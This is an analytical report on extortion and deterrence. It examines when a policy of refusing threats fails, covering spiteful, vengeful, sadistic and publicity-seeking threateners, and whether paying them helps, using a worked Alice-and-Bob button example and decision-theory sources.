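# Threateners who gain from harm itself and are not deterred by refusal

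## How refusal deters an ordinary threatener

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless that person meets a demand. A kidnapper who asks for ransom makes one, and so does a union that promises a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour. Game theorists, governments and some decision theorists have given potential victims much the same advice, which is to never give in and to let everybody know it, because a threatener who expects to get nothing has no reason to make the threat. This advice suits a threatener who wants the money and uses harm only as a means of getting it. It works much less well against a threatener who enjoys the victim's suffering, wants revenge on anyone who refuses, or ignores what the victim is likely to do.

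The concession is what the victim hands over or does to meet the demand. The execution cost is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, leaving aside any value they place on the harm. A refusal policy is a settled disposition never to meet a demand backed by a threat, and other people must know of it or be able to predict it. Someone who privately resolves to refuse while everyone expects them to give in does not have a refusal policy.

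In a stricter sense, "threat" covers only harm that the threatener would not inflict if it could not change the victim's behaviour. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, wrote that a threat is distinctive because the threatener announces an act that it would plainly prefer not to perform when the time comes. The legal scholar Einer Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, calls such threats contrived, meaning that the threatener would not have carried out the act had no threat been possible. Schelling suggested the word "warning" for cases in which the speaker would have reason to do the harm anyway, though writers disagree about where to draw the line between threats and warnings.

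### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann gives a small example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500 (the execution cost). She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000 (the concession).

In the game, Alice first decides whether to threaten Bob. If she does, Bob concedes or refuses, and if he refuses, Alice either carries out the threat or drops it. A companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, assigns a payoff to each outcome.

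| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat, or drops it after Bob refuses | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob concedes | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Alice is an ordinary threatener because she likes the concession best, then nothing happening, then carrying out her threat. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes this ordering part of its definition of a true threat: carrying it out must leave the threatener worse off than backing down or never having threatened.

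If Bob refuses, Alice can keep $10,000 by doing nothing or $9,500 by carrying out the threat, and she prefers the $10,000. Bob can predict this, so he would refuse, and Alice can predict his refusal, so she doesn't make the threat. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959, Daniel Ellsberg described threats as having a built-in implausibility because they are costly, even irrational, to carry out. A threatener therefore needs a way to commit itself to carrying out the threat. Schelling's examples include staking one's reputation on doing so, signing a contract with a third party, and delegating the threat to an agent who is paid for carrying it out and bears none of the further costs.

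Alice's commitment to pressing the button does not have to be very strong. If Bob thinks there is a chance *q* that she will press it after he refuses, refusing costs him an average of $10,000*q*, while paying costs him $1,000. If he considers only this threat, paying is cheaper whenever *q* is above one in ten.

Now take Alice's side, and write *p* for the chance that Bob concedes. If she is certain to press the button after a refusal, a threat leaves her on average with

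11,000*p* + 9,500(1 − *p*) = 9,500 + 1,500*p*.

She keeps $10,000 if she makes no threat, so threatening pays only when *p* is above one third. If Bob is certain to refuse, threatening leaves her with $9,500.

The result does not depend on her always following through. Let her press the button with chance *q* after a refusal, and let the threat cost her *k* to make, since threats take preparation and can damage a reputation (Baumann sets this cost aside for simplicity). Her expected gain over doing nothing is then

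1,000*p* − 500*q*(1 − *p*) − *k*.

At *p* = 0 this becomes −500*q* − *k*, which is never positive. Against someone certain to refuse, Alice can do no better than a free bluff, which earns her nothing.

Bob's policy only has to bring *p* below the point at which Alice breaks even, which is the execution cost divided by the sum of the execution cost and the concession. When the button costs Alice $500, that point is one third. If the button cost her $5,000, she would need Bob to concede more than five times in six to come out ahead. Even an ordinary threatener is hard to deter by refusal when the threat is cheap to carry out. If the button cost Alice $5, she would break even with about a half-percent chance of a concession, so Bob would have to refuse almost every time.

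Retaliation raises the chance of success that Alice needs to break even, whereas a refusal policy lowers her actual chance of success. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to use it whenever Alice uses hers, her execution cost is effectively $2,500, and she breaks even only if Bob concedes about 71 percent of the time.

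### Refusing once the threat has arrived

Bob's policy of refusing is useful before Alice makes a threat, but once she has made a believable one, refusing seems only to lose him $10,000. Schelling saw this difficulty and concluded that the time to show obstinacy is before the threatener commits itself. Once the committed threat has been made, he wrote, "it does no good to be incredulous". Bob therefore seems better off planning to refuse and then paying if Alice threatens him anyway.

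Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that Bob should refuse even then. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. They compare an agent and an accurate prediction of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, and it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's stays the same. Alice's forecast of Bob is like the second calculator. If Bob's decision procedure would lead him to pay when threatened, Alice foresees this and threatens him, and he ends up with $9,000. If it would lead him to refuse, she foresees that and leaves him alone with his $10,000. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, an agent considers only what an act causes. Bob would therefore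 treat Alice's forecast as fixed, compare $9,000 with nothing, and pay, which Alice can also foresee.

The paper's own example is harsher than Alice's button. A blackmailer holds a secret that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, and for that reason seldom receives one, though predictors do make mistakes. If the blackmailer wrongly takes a refuser for a payer 0.09 percent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which still beats a certain loss of $1,000. Above 0.1 percent, FDT recommends paying. (The paper gives 0.011 percent as a rate at which the agent should pay, apparently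 a slip for 0.11.) In Bob's case the corresponding figure is ten percent, assuming that Alice always threatens a payer and always presses the button on a refuser. FDT therefore recommends refusing only where a disposition to refuse prevents enough threats to make up for the losses from those that come anyway.

Bob could often get the same protection without a new theory of rational choice by binding himself in advance, as causal decision theory would recommend. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that causal decision theory recommends building agents that refuse blackmail, even though it recommends that an agent already facing blackmail pay. Causal decision theory and FDT give different advice about committing to refuse when the threatener's information predates the commitment. In the paper's example, an honest researcher has read an AI system's original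 source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident of payment. After the researcher has read the code but before any virus goes out, the system has a chance to rewrite itself to refuse. Under causal decision theory, the rewrite has no use because nothing the system does now can change what the researcher read. A system that follows this theory and is sure the researcher already expects payment would spend up to $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser. FDT recommends the rewrite because the researcher, reasoning from the original code, would have foreseen it.

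Philosophers still dispute FDT. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) calls it an interesting alternative but defends causal decision theory on Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, in which a predictor has already put a large sum in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would decline a small sum in plain sight. A policy of refusing threats can be justified whichever side is right. Most threateners have never seen anyone's source code and go by what they have heard, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) observes that modelling another agent's decision function is very similar to judging it by its reputation. If Bob expects to meet more people like Alice, he has an ordinary causal reason to refuse her, because paying would show the others that he pays. Baumann likewise notes that giving in can cost well over the sum demanded if it attracts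 further demands.

### What the argument takes for granted

Governments have adopted this reasoning largely unchanged. In a directive on hostages held abroad, the U.S. Government (2015) ruled out ransom, prisoner releases and policy changes, on the ground that this protects Americans by "removing a key incentive for hostage-takers". Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, thought this logic must be incomplete, since terrorists kept taking hostages. Part of their explanation is that governments do not always keep the pledge. The Reagan administration traded arms for three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was ready to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974. If a valuable enough hostage can tempt a government to concede, its *p* is above zero, and captors can try to seize such a hostage.

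But even a believed pledge would not be enough. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. Sandler and Arce report the paper's conclusion that the policy's success depends, among other things, on the terrorists gaining only from concessions. A group that also gains from publicity or martyrdom may take hostages even if it fully believes that nobody will pay.

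Baumann raises a different difficulty, in which Alice and Bob can predict each other perfectly. Alice may foresee Bob's refusal and give up, but Baumann finds it just as plausible that she binds herself to press the button if he refuses, and that Bob foresees this and pays. He sees no obvious solution. Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer cannot stop her program either, but refusal still protects the victim because she consults her prediction of the victim's response before she starts it. If Alice bound herself without first considering what Bob would do, and Bob refused, she would get no money and would still ruin him. Schelling allowed for the case where the threatener does not notice the victim's obstinacy and commits itself anyway, so that both sides lose.

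Deterrence by refusal therefore assumes that carrying out the threat is a net loss to the threatener, and that the threatener considers the victim's likely response when deciding whether to threaten. Both assumptions hold for Alice. If she valued Bob's ruin at more than $500, she would gain by pressing the button even with no hope of a concession. If she ignored his likely response, even a firm reputation for refusing could not keep her from threatening him. This report covers what happens when either assumption is false.

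## When carrying out the threat is itself rewarding

Suppose now that Alice dislikes Bob, so she values his losses as well as her own gains. Let *s*, her spite weight, be the value she places on each dollar Bob loses, measured in dollars of her own gain. At *s* = 0 she is the ordinary threatener, who wants some of Bob's money but does not otherwise care how much he has. At *s* = 0.1 she would give up to ten cents to see him lose a dollar.

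Game theorists formalize such preferences in much the same way. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a 2003 model in which Morgan and Steiglitz subtract a fraction β of the other player's payoff from each player's own. They call β the degree of spite. It ranges from 0, for a player who ignores the other's payoff, to 1, for a player who cares only about the difference between the two payoffs. Alice's options rank in the same order whether we subtract a share of what Bob has or add the same share of what he loses.

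### How little spite it takes

Pressing the button costs Alice $500 and costs Bob $10,000, so once he has refused, pressing it is worth

10,000*s* − 500

to her. This is positive whenever *s* is above 0.05. At *s* = 0.06 Alice comes out $100 ahead, in her own terms, by ruining Bob, and she does so with no hope of payment. His reputation for refusing gives her no reason to leave him alone. She would still rather have the $1,000, which is why she bothers to make a demand, though whether a bargain with her would hold is a separate matter.

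The threshold is the execution cost divided by the victim's loss. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses the inverse, the loss divided by the cost, which Baumann calls the threat ratio. For Alice's button the ratio is 20, so the threshold is one twentieth. If the button cost her $5, the threshold would fall to 0.0005, and she would need to value each dollar Bob lost at only a twentieth of a cent. If it wiped out all of her own money along with his, she would have to care more about his loss than about her own. When a threat is easy to carry out and very damaging, such as wiping a stranger's files with one keystroke, the threatener therefore needs only slight spite, because even a faint dislike adds up over a large enough loss.

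Spite below the threshold still makes refusal less effective. At *s* = 0.04, pressing the button after a refusal leaves Alice $100 worse off in her own terms instead of $500. A concession is also worth slightly more to her, since she enjoys Bob's loss of the $1,000 as well as her own gain. If she is certain to follow through, she breaks even when Bob has about a nine percent chance of conceding, compared with one in three without spite. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the same two effects in conflicts generally. A spiteful agent minds mutual destruction less because its counterpart also loses, and finds winning more rewarding because the counterpart ends up with less.

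Retaliation can deter some people whom refusal cannot. If Bob is sure to strike back with the button that Baumann gives him, Alice's cost is $2,500 and Bob's total loss is $11,000, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* puts the new threat ratio at 4.4. The spite threshold rises from 0.05 to about 0.23. It would be 0.25 if retaliating did not also cost Bob $1,000, which a spiteful Alice enjoys. An Alice with a weight of 0.1 gains $500 by pressing her button when Bob has none, and loses $1,400 when he has one. Baumann also suggests that potential victims hide what they care about, so that a threatener cannot find the most effective threat. This helps against a spiteful threatener too because, like retaliation, it reduces the victim's loss per dollar the threatener spends.

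An ordinary threatener also has some reason to keep a threat modest. A bigger threat costs more to carry out, and Baumann concludes that extortionists would not necessarily choose arbitrarily big ones. Above the spite threshold, this reason disappears. If each dollar of destruction costs Alice five cents and gives her pleasure worth six cents, she wants as much destruction as she can get. This assumes that the cost and pleasure per dollar stay constant. A real person would presumably stop wanting more destruction at some point, but Bob's refusal policy does not determine where that point is.

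### Following through and starting

*Extortion and trade negotiations* compares carrying out a threat with backing down and with never having threatened. For a threatener with no hope of payment, these comparisons yield two tests. The threatener passes the follow-through test if, once the victim has refused, it prefers carrying out the threat to dropping it. It passes the entry test if it prefers making the threat, being refused and carrying it out to never having threatened.

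A threatener who passes the follow-through test is believable without the contracts or staked reputations Schelling described, because the victim can see that it will want to do the harm when the time comes. Passing the entry test is worse for the victim, because the threatener then gains overall from making the threat and carrying it out, even when it is certain of a refusal.

With a fixed spite weight, both tests always give the same answer. If Alice drops her threat, she has the $10,000 she started with, so if she prefers pressing the button to dropping the threat, she also prefers it to never having made the threat. A sadist who values Bob's ruin at more than $500 passes both tests.

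If refusal itself changes how the threatener feels, she may carry out the threat after a refusal even though foreseeing that refusal would have deterred her. Suppose Alice is vengeful but has no wish to harm Bob until he says no. His refusal feels to her like losing $800. Revenge would restore $700 of that, but pressing the button still costs $500. If she drops the threat, she is down $800. If she presses the button, she is down 800 − 700 + 500, or $600. So she presses it, and Bob loses everything. But she would have been better off leaving him alone, and she will do so if she foresees the refusal.

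This does not depend much on the particular numbers. As long as revenge costs something and at most makes up for the hurt of the refusal, Alice ends up worse off than if she had never asked. To pass the entry test, she would need to value revenge at more than $1,300, enough to cover both the hurt and the cost of the button. Someone who valued revenge that much would welcome an insult for the chance to avenge it.

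Vengeful Alice is in one respect easier to deter than the ordinary Alice who has bound herself to press the button. A refusal costs her $600 instead of $500, so she breaks even only if Bob pays 37.5 percent of the time. She is dangerous because she does not have to bind herself and may misjudge him. If she thinks Bob has a 60 percent chance of paying, she expects to gain $360, so she makes the threat and ruins him if he refuses.

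All of this assumes that she wants to avenge the refusal. Suppose instead that Bob insulted her years ago, and that she already feels $800 worse off before she makes any demand. The figures are the same, but now she can either stay $800 worse off or press the button and end up $600 worse off. She gains $200 by ruining him, whatever he answers. A grudge that predates the threat therefore passes both tests, and a policy of refusing does not deter her.

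### Anger that depends on surprise

In some economic models, events can switch a player's vengefulness on or off. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, define a player's frustration as how far the best payoff the player can still expect falls short of the payoff first expected, or zero if there is no shortfall. They quote the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz on people who never expected to reach their goals: "Their hopes are not dashed if they have no hopes."

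*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) applies the idea to a game over $20. The first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, he can accept, which gives her $17 and him $3, or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. His utility is his own money minus the product of his sensitivity to anger, his frustration and her money. His sensitivity times his frustration therefore acts as a spite weight, which is zero until something disappoints him.

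If he expected her to share, a grab cuts the most he can expect from $13 to $3, so his frustration is 10. Punishing her costs him $3 and costs her $17, so he does it when ten times his sensitivity exceeds 3/17 (about 0.18), which is again his cost divided by her loss. If he expected her to grab, he isn't frustrated, and he accepts the $3 however irritable he is by temperament.

In extortion, this makes a known refusal policy more powerful than in the $800 example. A threatener who is certain of a refusal will not be frustrated by it, and so will not even want revenge. Battigalli and colleagues find that when players predict one another correctly and do not randomise, frustration never arises in actual play and matters only for what would happen if somebody deviated. On this account, a threatener who takes revenge for a refusal has usually misjudged the victim.

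The model probably oversimplifies anger. People can resent an insult they expected, and Battigalli and colleagues acknowledge that counting only material disappointments is restrictive. In the simplest of their three versions, a frustrated player also lashes out at anyone within reach, whether or not that person is to blame. They illustrate this with a study that found more reports of husbands assaulting their wives after the local football team lost a game it had been favoured to win. A threatener like this might hurt a hostage because the getaway car broke down, and no policy on ransoms would let the hostage's family prevent that.

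Dufwenberg and colleagues also ran their game in a laboratory, where some of the second players could send a message before the first player chose. Threats in these messages changed what the players expected, increased costly punishment and deterred grabs. These players were defending a share rather than demanding ransom, so the result bears on extortion only by analogy. If the analogy holds, making a threat raises the threatener's own hopes, so a refusal angers it more than it would have without the threat.

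### Killing a hostage without spite

A threatener can follow through on a threat without valuing the harm at all. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, extend a game that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1976. A kidnapper demands a ransom *D*, the hostage's family offers *C*, and the kidnapper may then kill the hostage in a way that Selten treats as non-rational, with probability

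*a*(1 − *C*/*D*),

where *a* lies between 0 and 1. Full payment removes this danger, and an offer of nothing raises it to *a*. Killing the hostage never improves the kidnapper's position in Selten's version. The threat has some force anyway, because he might do it against his own interest.

Even so, the kidnapper can be deterred. If the family is certain to offer nothing, kidnapping can bring him only penalties: one if he releases the hostage and the police catch him, another if he kills the hostage and gets away, and a third if he kills the hostage and they catch him. He faces none of these if he stays at home. He loses control after the family refuses, so when he decides whether to kidnap anyone, he still considers what the family will do.

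Iqbal and colleagues add the possibility that the kidnapper's chance of capture depends on whether the hostage lives. If the police are more likely to catch him after he frees the hostage, perhaps because the hostage can describe him, deliberately killing the hostage may become his best choice. He then passes the follow-through test even with a spite weight of zero. He still fails the entry test, because every outcome without a ransom leaves him worse off than if he had not kidnapped anyone. The family therefore cannot infer from his willingness to kill that refusal would have failed to deter him.

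### Spite and sadism

The spite weight treats Bob's loss as a sum of money and doesn't specify what Alice values about it. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, who study conflict between future AI systems, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". They give three examples. Generalized spite is a wish to frustrate others in general. Vengefulness, or retributivism, is a wish to harm those who seem to have wronged the agent or violated some norm. Group-specific spite is directed at anyone associated with a particular group.

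The word "intrinsically" excludes punishment that an agent inflicts only for its effects. If Alice ruins Bob only so that her next victim will pay, she is not being spiteful in this sense. The biologist W. D. Hamilton used "spite" for a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more, and the behavior of an ordinary Alice who had bound herself to press the button would fit that description. Defining spite by motive is more useful here, because Alice's motive determines whether she would stop once harming people no longer brought in money.

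People seem to take revenge partly for its own sake. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which reports that people take revenge in economic games even when they know they will not meet the other player again. When deciding how severe a punishment should be, people also attend more to whether it matches the offence than to whether it deters future harm. Participants do cite deterrence when researchers ask them to justify their revenge, but Jackson and colleagues point to evidence that this is a rationalization.

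Jim Buhler's *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* defines sadism as wanting others to suffer more for its own sake, at least in some circumstances. (S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.) The definition does not require pleasure, so it includes someone who wants an enemy to suffer because the enemy deserves it and who feels only that justice has been done. It therefore also covers vengeance and group hatred when the aim is the victim's suffering.

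A spiteful agent wants to thwart what the victim wants, while a sadist wants the victim to feel bad. These outcomes usually occur together, and Buhler suspects that most human acts that look spiteful aim at the victim's distress, a combination Buhler calls spiteful sadism. But either can occur without the other. A sadist may happily hurt someone who consents to it, while a purely spiteful person gets nothing out of doing what the victim wants. A sadist has no interest in hurting a target that seems to have preferences but no feelings (Buhler's examples include Alexa and ChatGPT), but a spiteful person might still enjoy thwarting it. And if Alice secretly destroyed the money that Bob meant to leave to his children, and he died without finding out, she would have satisfied her spite but not any sadistic desire to make Bob himself suffer.

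This affects which of the victim's losses the spite weight multiplies. Bob might make himself a less rewarding target for a sadist by showing no distress, since Buhler expects sadists to want to witness suffering or otherwise be sure of it. That would not help against someone who only wants Bob's plans to fail. Buhler also thinks some spite may be worth having because it can protect those who have it from bullies, and would therefore like to be able to reduce sadism without reducing spite.

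### Which assumption each threatener breaks

The table applies the two tests to each type and shows which assumption fails, either that carrying out the threat is a net loss or that the threatener considers the victim's response. Every entry describes a case where the victim refuses and any satisfaction or gain from the harm outweighs the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat.

| Threatener | Prefers to follow through? | Better off than if it had never threatened? | Assumption that fails |
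|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No | Neither |
| Generally spiteful or sadistic | Yes | Yes | Net loss |
| Vengeful over the refusal | Yes | No, if revenge only makes up for the hurt | Net loss, but only once the victim has refused |
| Vengeful over an earlier wrong | Yes | Yes | Net loss |
| Hates a group | Yes, against its members | Yes, against its members | Net loss, for those victims |
| Gains from the harm in another way | Yes | Usually | Net loss |
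| Ignores the victim's policy | No, but may have bound itself | No | Considering the response |

A generally spiteful or sadistic Alice does not really need to make a threat, because she would gain just as much by pressing the button without a word. She makes a demand because Bob might give in or, if she is a sadist, because she enjoys his fear while he decides. Her demand may not be a threat in the strict sense.

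Someone who hates a group has a higher spite weight towards its members than towards other people. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) allows for this by giving each player a separate weight for every other player, so one player can be partly altruistic towards a second, partly spiteful towards a third and neutral towards a fourth. If Alice's spite weight is zero for most people and 0.2 for members of Bob's group, a refusal policy protects most people from her but does not protect Bob. The policy may have worked well for his neighbours, and for him against people who had nothing against his group, but that is little evidence that it will protect him from someone like Alice.

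Some threateners gain from the harm without caring what it does to the victim. For them, a fixed benefit *g* replaces the 10,000*s* in Alice's payoff, and they follow through when *g* exceeds the execution cost. Publicity is the standard example. In the model that Sandler and Arce review, a fanatical group may gain overall even when its attack fails. The size of *g* depends more on the audience than on the victim, so the group may gain more from a modest harm that gets wide coverage than from a severe one that nobody hears about.

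A threat can also bring rewarding publicity even if it is never carried out. A group that becomes famous by seizing hostages may release them unharmed after its demands are refused, because killing them would do the group more harm than good. The group prefers not to carry out the threat, but the prospect of refusal would not have deterred it from seizing the hostages.

Zartman (2003), in *Negotiating with Terrorists*, draws a similar line between contingent terrorists, who take hostages only to trade them, and absolute terrorists, whose act is complete in itself. Zartman writes that absolute terrorists do not want society whole again but "want it wounded and bleeding". Between the two are conditional absolutes, who use suicidal tactics in support of demands that a government could in principle discuss, such as territory or independence. The bomber in such a group may be impossible to bargain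 with, while the organizer, who does not die, calculates carefully. A government trying to judge whether its refusals can deter the group therefore has to look at what the organizer gains, and the bomber's willingness to die is a poor guide to that.

Reputation is a more awkward kind of outside gain. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that a mafia may win respect by carrying out its threats, and that following through makes later threats more credible. Suppose that ruining Bob convinces Carol to pay Alice $1,000. Alice is then $500 ahead after Bob's refusal, so his policy has not deterred her, even though she bears him no ill will. But she gains only because Carol pays. If everyone Alice might threaten refused, and she knew it, ruining Bob would not help her extort anyone else and she would be an ordinary threatener again, whereas a threatener who enjoys suffering would still gain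 from causing it.

The remaining type of threatener breaks the other assumption. Suppose Alice has no spite, but she threatens everyone she meets without considering who is likely to pay, and she has bound herself to carry out every threat. When Bob refuses, carrying out the threat costs her $500 and him $10,000. Selten's kidnapper may lose control after a low offer, but unlike this Alice, he considers the family's response before he starts. She may have misread Bob's reputation, never heard of it, or copied a tactic that worked on other people. A sadist gets something she wanted when Bob refuses, so she has no mistake to correct, but each refusal leaves this Alice poorer by her own standards. If she notices, she has a reason to start paying attention to whom she threatens, and if she doesn't, she may eventually run out of money.

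## Whether conceding to such a threatener works

Even if refusing will not stop a spiteful Alice, paying her helps Bob only if it makes the harm less likely. His reason to believe that it will is called assurance. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, take the idea from Schelling, who pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also implies "And if you stop I won't". Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Similarly, Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he thought the United States would try to overthrow him whatever he did.

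Once ordinary Alice has Bob's $1,000, she has no reason to press the button, because pressing it would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, writes that scholars of international conflict have tended for this reason to treat assurance, that a threatener will spare those who comply, as automatic. Bob can also safely pay an Alice who wants revenge only on people who refuse her, because paying leaves her with nothing to avenge. But an Alice who simply enjoys his ruin may still want it after he has paid.

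### What a single payment buys

Suppose Alice's spite weight is 0.2. If Bob refuses, pressing the button is worth 10,000 × 0.2 − 500, or $1,500, to her. If he pays her $1,000, he still has $9,000, and destroying that is worth 9,000 × 0.2 − 500, or $1,300, so she still presses the button. Bob ends up with nothing either way, but if he pays, Alice is $1,000 richer than if he had refused.

Much milder spite produces the same result. After Bob pays $1,000, Alice still gains by pressing if her spite weight is above 500/9,000, or about 0.056. If he refuses, she gains by pressing if it is above 0.05. So only if her spite weight is between 0.05 and about 0.056 would she ruin Bob if he refused but voluntarily spare him if he paid.

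Pauly describes a related problem for governments, the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a coercer's threat more credible also make its promise of restraint less credible. Pauly thinks governments can get around it, for example by separating their demands so that each concession removes some of the punishment. This is harder for Alice, because the preference for harm that makes her threat believable also makes her promise unbelievable.

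Bob could make himself safe with a much larger payment. If he hands over $7,500, destroying his remaining $2,500 would give Alice exactly $500 worth of satisfaction, which is what pressing the button costs her. If he pays a dollar more, she prefers to leave him alone. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) mentions a legend in which the citizens of Rome gave Attila the Hun all their gold and so made the city less worth conquering, but it regards such cases as unlikely. This method works only if the payment reduces the harm that the threatener can still do. If Bob earns his money back, Alice again has a reason to destroy it, and if she is threatening to break his legs, paying her does not reduce her ability to do so.

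Paying can make sense even if Bob isn't certain it will work. As Pauly puts it, every concession includes a bet that the coercer will hold back. If Alice presses the button, Bob loses everything he owns, including the $1,000, so on this one occasion even a slight chance that she will relent makes paying worthwhile. The bet is worse when the harm is separate from the money. If Bob would give $10,000 to avoid a broken leg, paying $1,000 makes sense only if it lowers the chance of the injury by more than ten percentage points. Paying won't lower the chance that much if the threatener is a sadist who would enjoy the injury just as much after being paid.

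### A game without binding promises

In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) analyse a threatener who cannot commit to doing the harm if the victim refuses, or to holding back if the victim pays. The threatener can do the harm only once, but until then can take a payment and repeat the threat.

The lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) describe a game of this kind. In each period, the victim first chooses how much to pay, if anything, and the threatener then decides whether to do the harm. If it does, the game ends, the victim suffers a loss and the threatener receives a payoff *b*, which is negative if it loses more than it gains by doing the harm. Otherwise, the game continues to the next period. Both players value a dollar in the next period at a fraction δ (the discount factor) of a dollar now.

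For ordinary Alice, *b* is −$500, and Shavell and Spier find that a threatener like her cannot extract any money. Unlimited time doesn't help her, because in every period she would still rather drop the threat than carry it out.

Schwarz and Sonin find an exception to this result for threateners who can do the harm in small pieces or take small risks of causing it. The French diplomat d'Eon de Beaumont had secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain, and threatened to reveal them unless the king sent money and let d'Eon stay in England. Revealing them would have made d'Eon a hated traitor, so the crown did not take the threat seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet containing scraps of the letters, and the king gave in. A small leak does the blackmailer little harm and keeps most of the secret available for further threats. A threatener who answers every missed payment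 with another small step can therefore extract a stream of payments, even though it would hate to carry out the threat in full.

When doing the harm benefits the threatener, the outcome depends on whether the game has a known last period. Suppose it lasts ten periods, the discount factor is 0.9, and pressing the button is always worth $1,500 to Alice. In the tenth period there are no later payments to wait for, so she presses it whether or not Bob pays, and he therefore pays nothing. In the ninth period, Alice knows that waiting would only let her press the button a period later, which is worth $1,350 to her now, so she presses it at once. Bob expects this and again pays nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so Alice ruins Bob in the first period and he never pays her anything.

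Bob would pay the threatener enough to make sparing him worth her while, and they would both prefer that to the outcome they get. But he can't buy her restraint, because she can always take his last payment and then press the button.

Shavell and Spier show that if the game has no last period, the victim can hold off the harm with a stream of payments. Alice does not press the button because doing so would end her income from Bob.

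### The price of holding her off

Suppose Bob pays Alice *x* dollars each period. Each payment is worth 1.2*x* to her, because she gets the money and also enjoys his losing it. She can press the button as soon as she has pocketed a payment, so the payments still to come must be worth at least $1,500 to her. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth

1.2*x*(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10.8*x*,

which comes to $1,500 when *x* is about $139.

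This assumes that Bob pays out of his income, so the full $10,000 stays at risk. It also assumes that Alice can destroy his money only once, that her spite stays constant, and that neither knows of a date when the payments will stop.

The lecture slides' formula would give a lower minimum of $125, because it counts the payment Alice is about to receive as part of her reason to wait. The extra $14 keeps her from taking a payment and then pressing the button anyway. *Money Or Reputation* (Leppämäki, 2025) finds a similar premium in a model of blackmail, where it compensates the blackmailer for keeping the secret after being paid.

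Payments of $139 a period have a present value of $1,389, far less than the $10,000 Bob would otherwise lose. He would be willing to pay up to $1,000 a period. In the slides' version of the game, any payment between the minimum and the maximum can prevent the harm, depending on what each player expects of the other. Schwarz and Sonin get a more definite answer by letting the victim adjust the payments gradually. If Bob slightly reduces a generous payment, Alice still has no reason to destroy him, so her threat to do so over a small shortfall is not believable. The payments then settle at the minimum.

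In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a victim at the other extreme. Two people share a desert island, and one has a bomb that would kill them both and is known to be someone who carries out every threat, even at great cost to himself. He forces the other to work for him, limited only by the need to leave his victim a life worth living. The victim can escape by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, because the man with the bomb does not want to die. If Bob did the same, Alice would no longer have a reason to wait and would press the button.

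Bob's payments therefore protect him only while Alice expects them to continue. Even with no last period, the game has another equilibrium in which Alice ruins Bob immediately because she expects no payments, and he pays nothing because he expects her to ruin him. A reputation for never paying would protect him from ordinary Alice, but it makes this outcome more likely with the spiteful one. For payments to work, Bob would have to convince her that he will go on paying for years, and she would have to be patient enough to value the later payments. The minimum payment would rise from $139 to $1,250 a period if the discount factor were 0.5 instead of 0.9, either because she was less patient or because the arrangement was more likely to break down.

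Payments may also make the threatener stronger. Alice could use Bob's money to reduce the cost of pressing the button, although even if pressing it were free, the minimum would rise only to about $185. Schwarz and Sonin study this problem for a strong country that collects tribute from a weak one. If an extra dollar matters equally to a country however rich or poor it is, some rising stream of payments can always keep the peace. If losses hurt more as a country gets poorer, there may be no such stream, because the weak country may prefer fighting now to facing larger demands later.

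The price depends heavily on the assumption that Alice can ruin Bob only once. Suppose his $10,000 grew back each period and she could destroy it each time. She could then get $1,500 worth of enjoyment from pressing the button every period instead of once. If Bob could punish her only by ending his payments for good once she pressed it, he would have to pay her about $1,389 a period, ten times as much as before.

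### When a bargain is possible

Now suppose that Alice could bind herself to spare Bob in return for one payment. Ruining him is worth $1,500 to her and each dollar he pays is worth $1.20, so the least she would accept is $1,250. Her original demand for $1,000 therefore seems odd, because taking it and sparing him would be worth only $1,200 to her, $300 less than ruining him. At any spite weight above one sixth, she would rather ruin Bob than spare him for $1,000.

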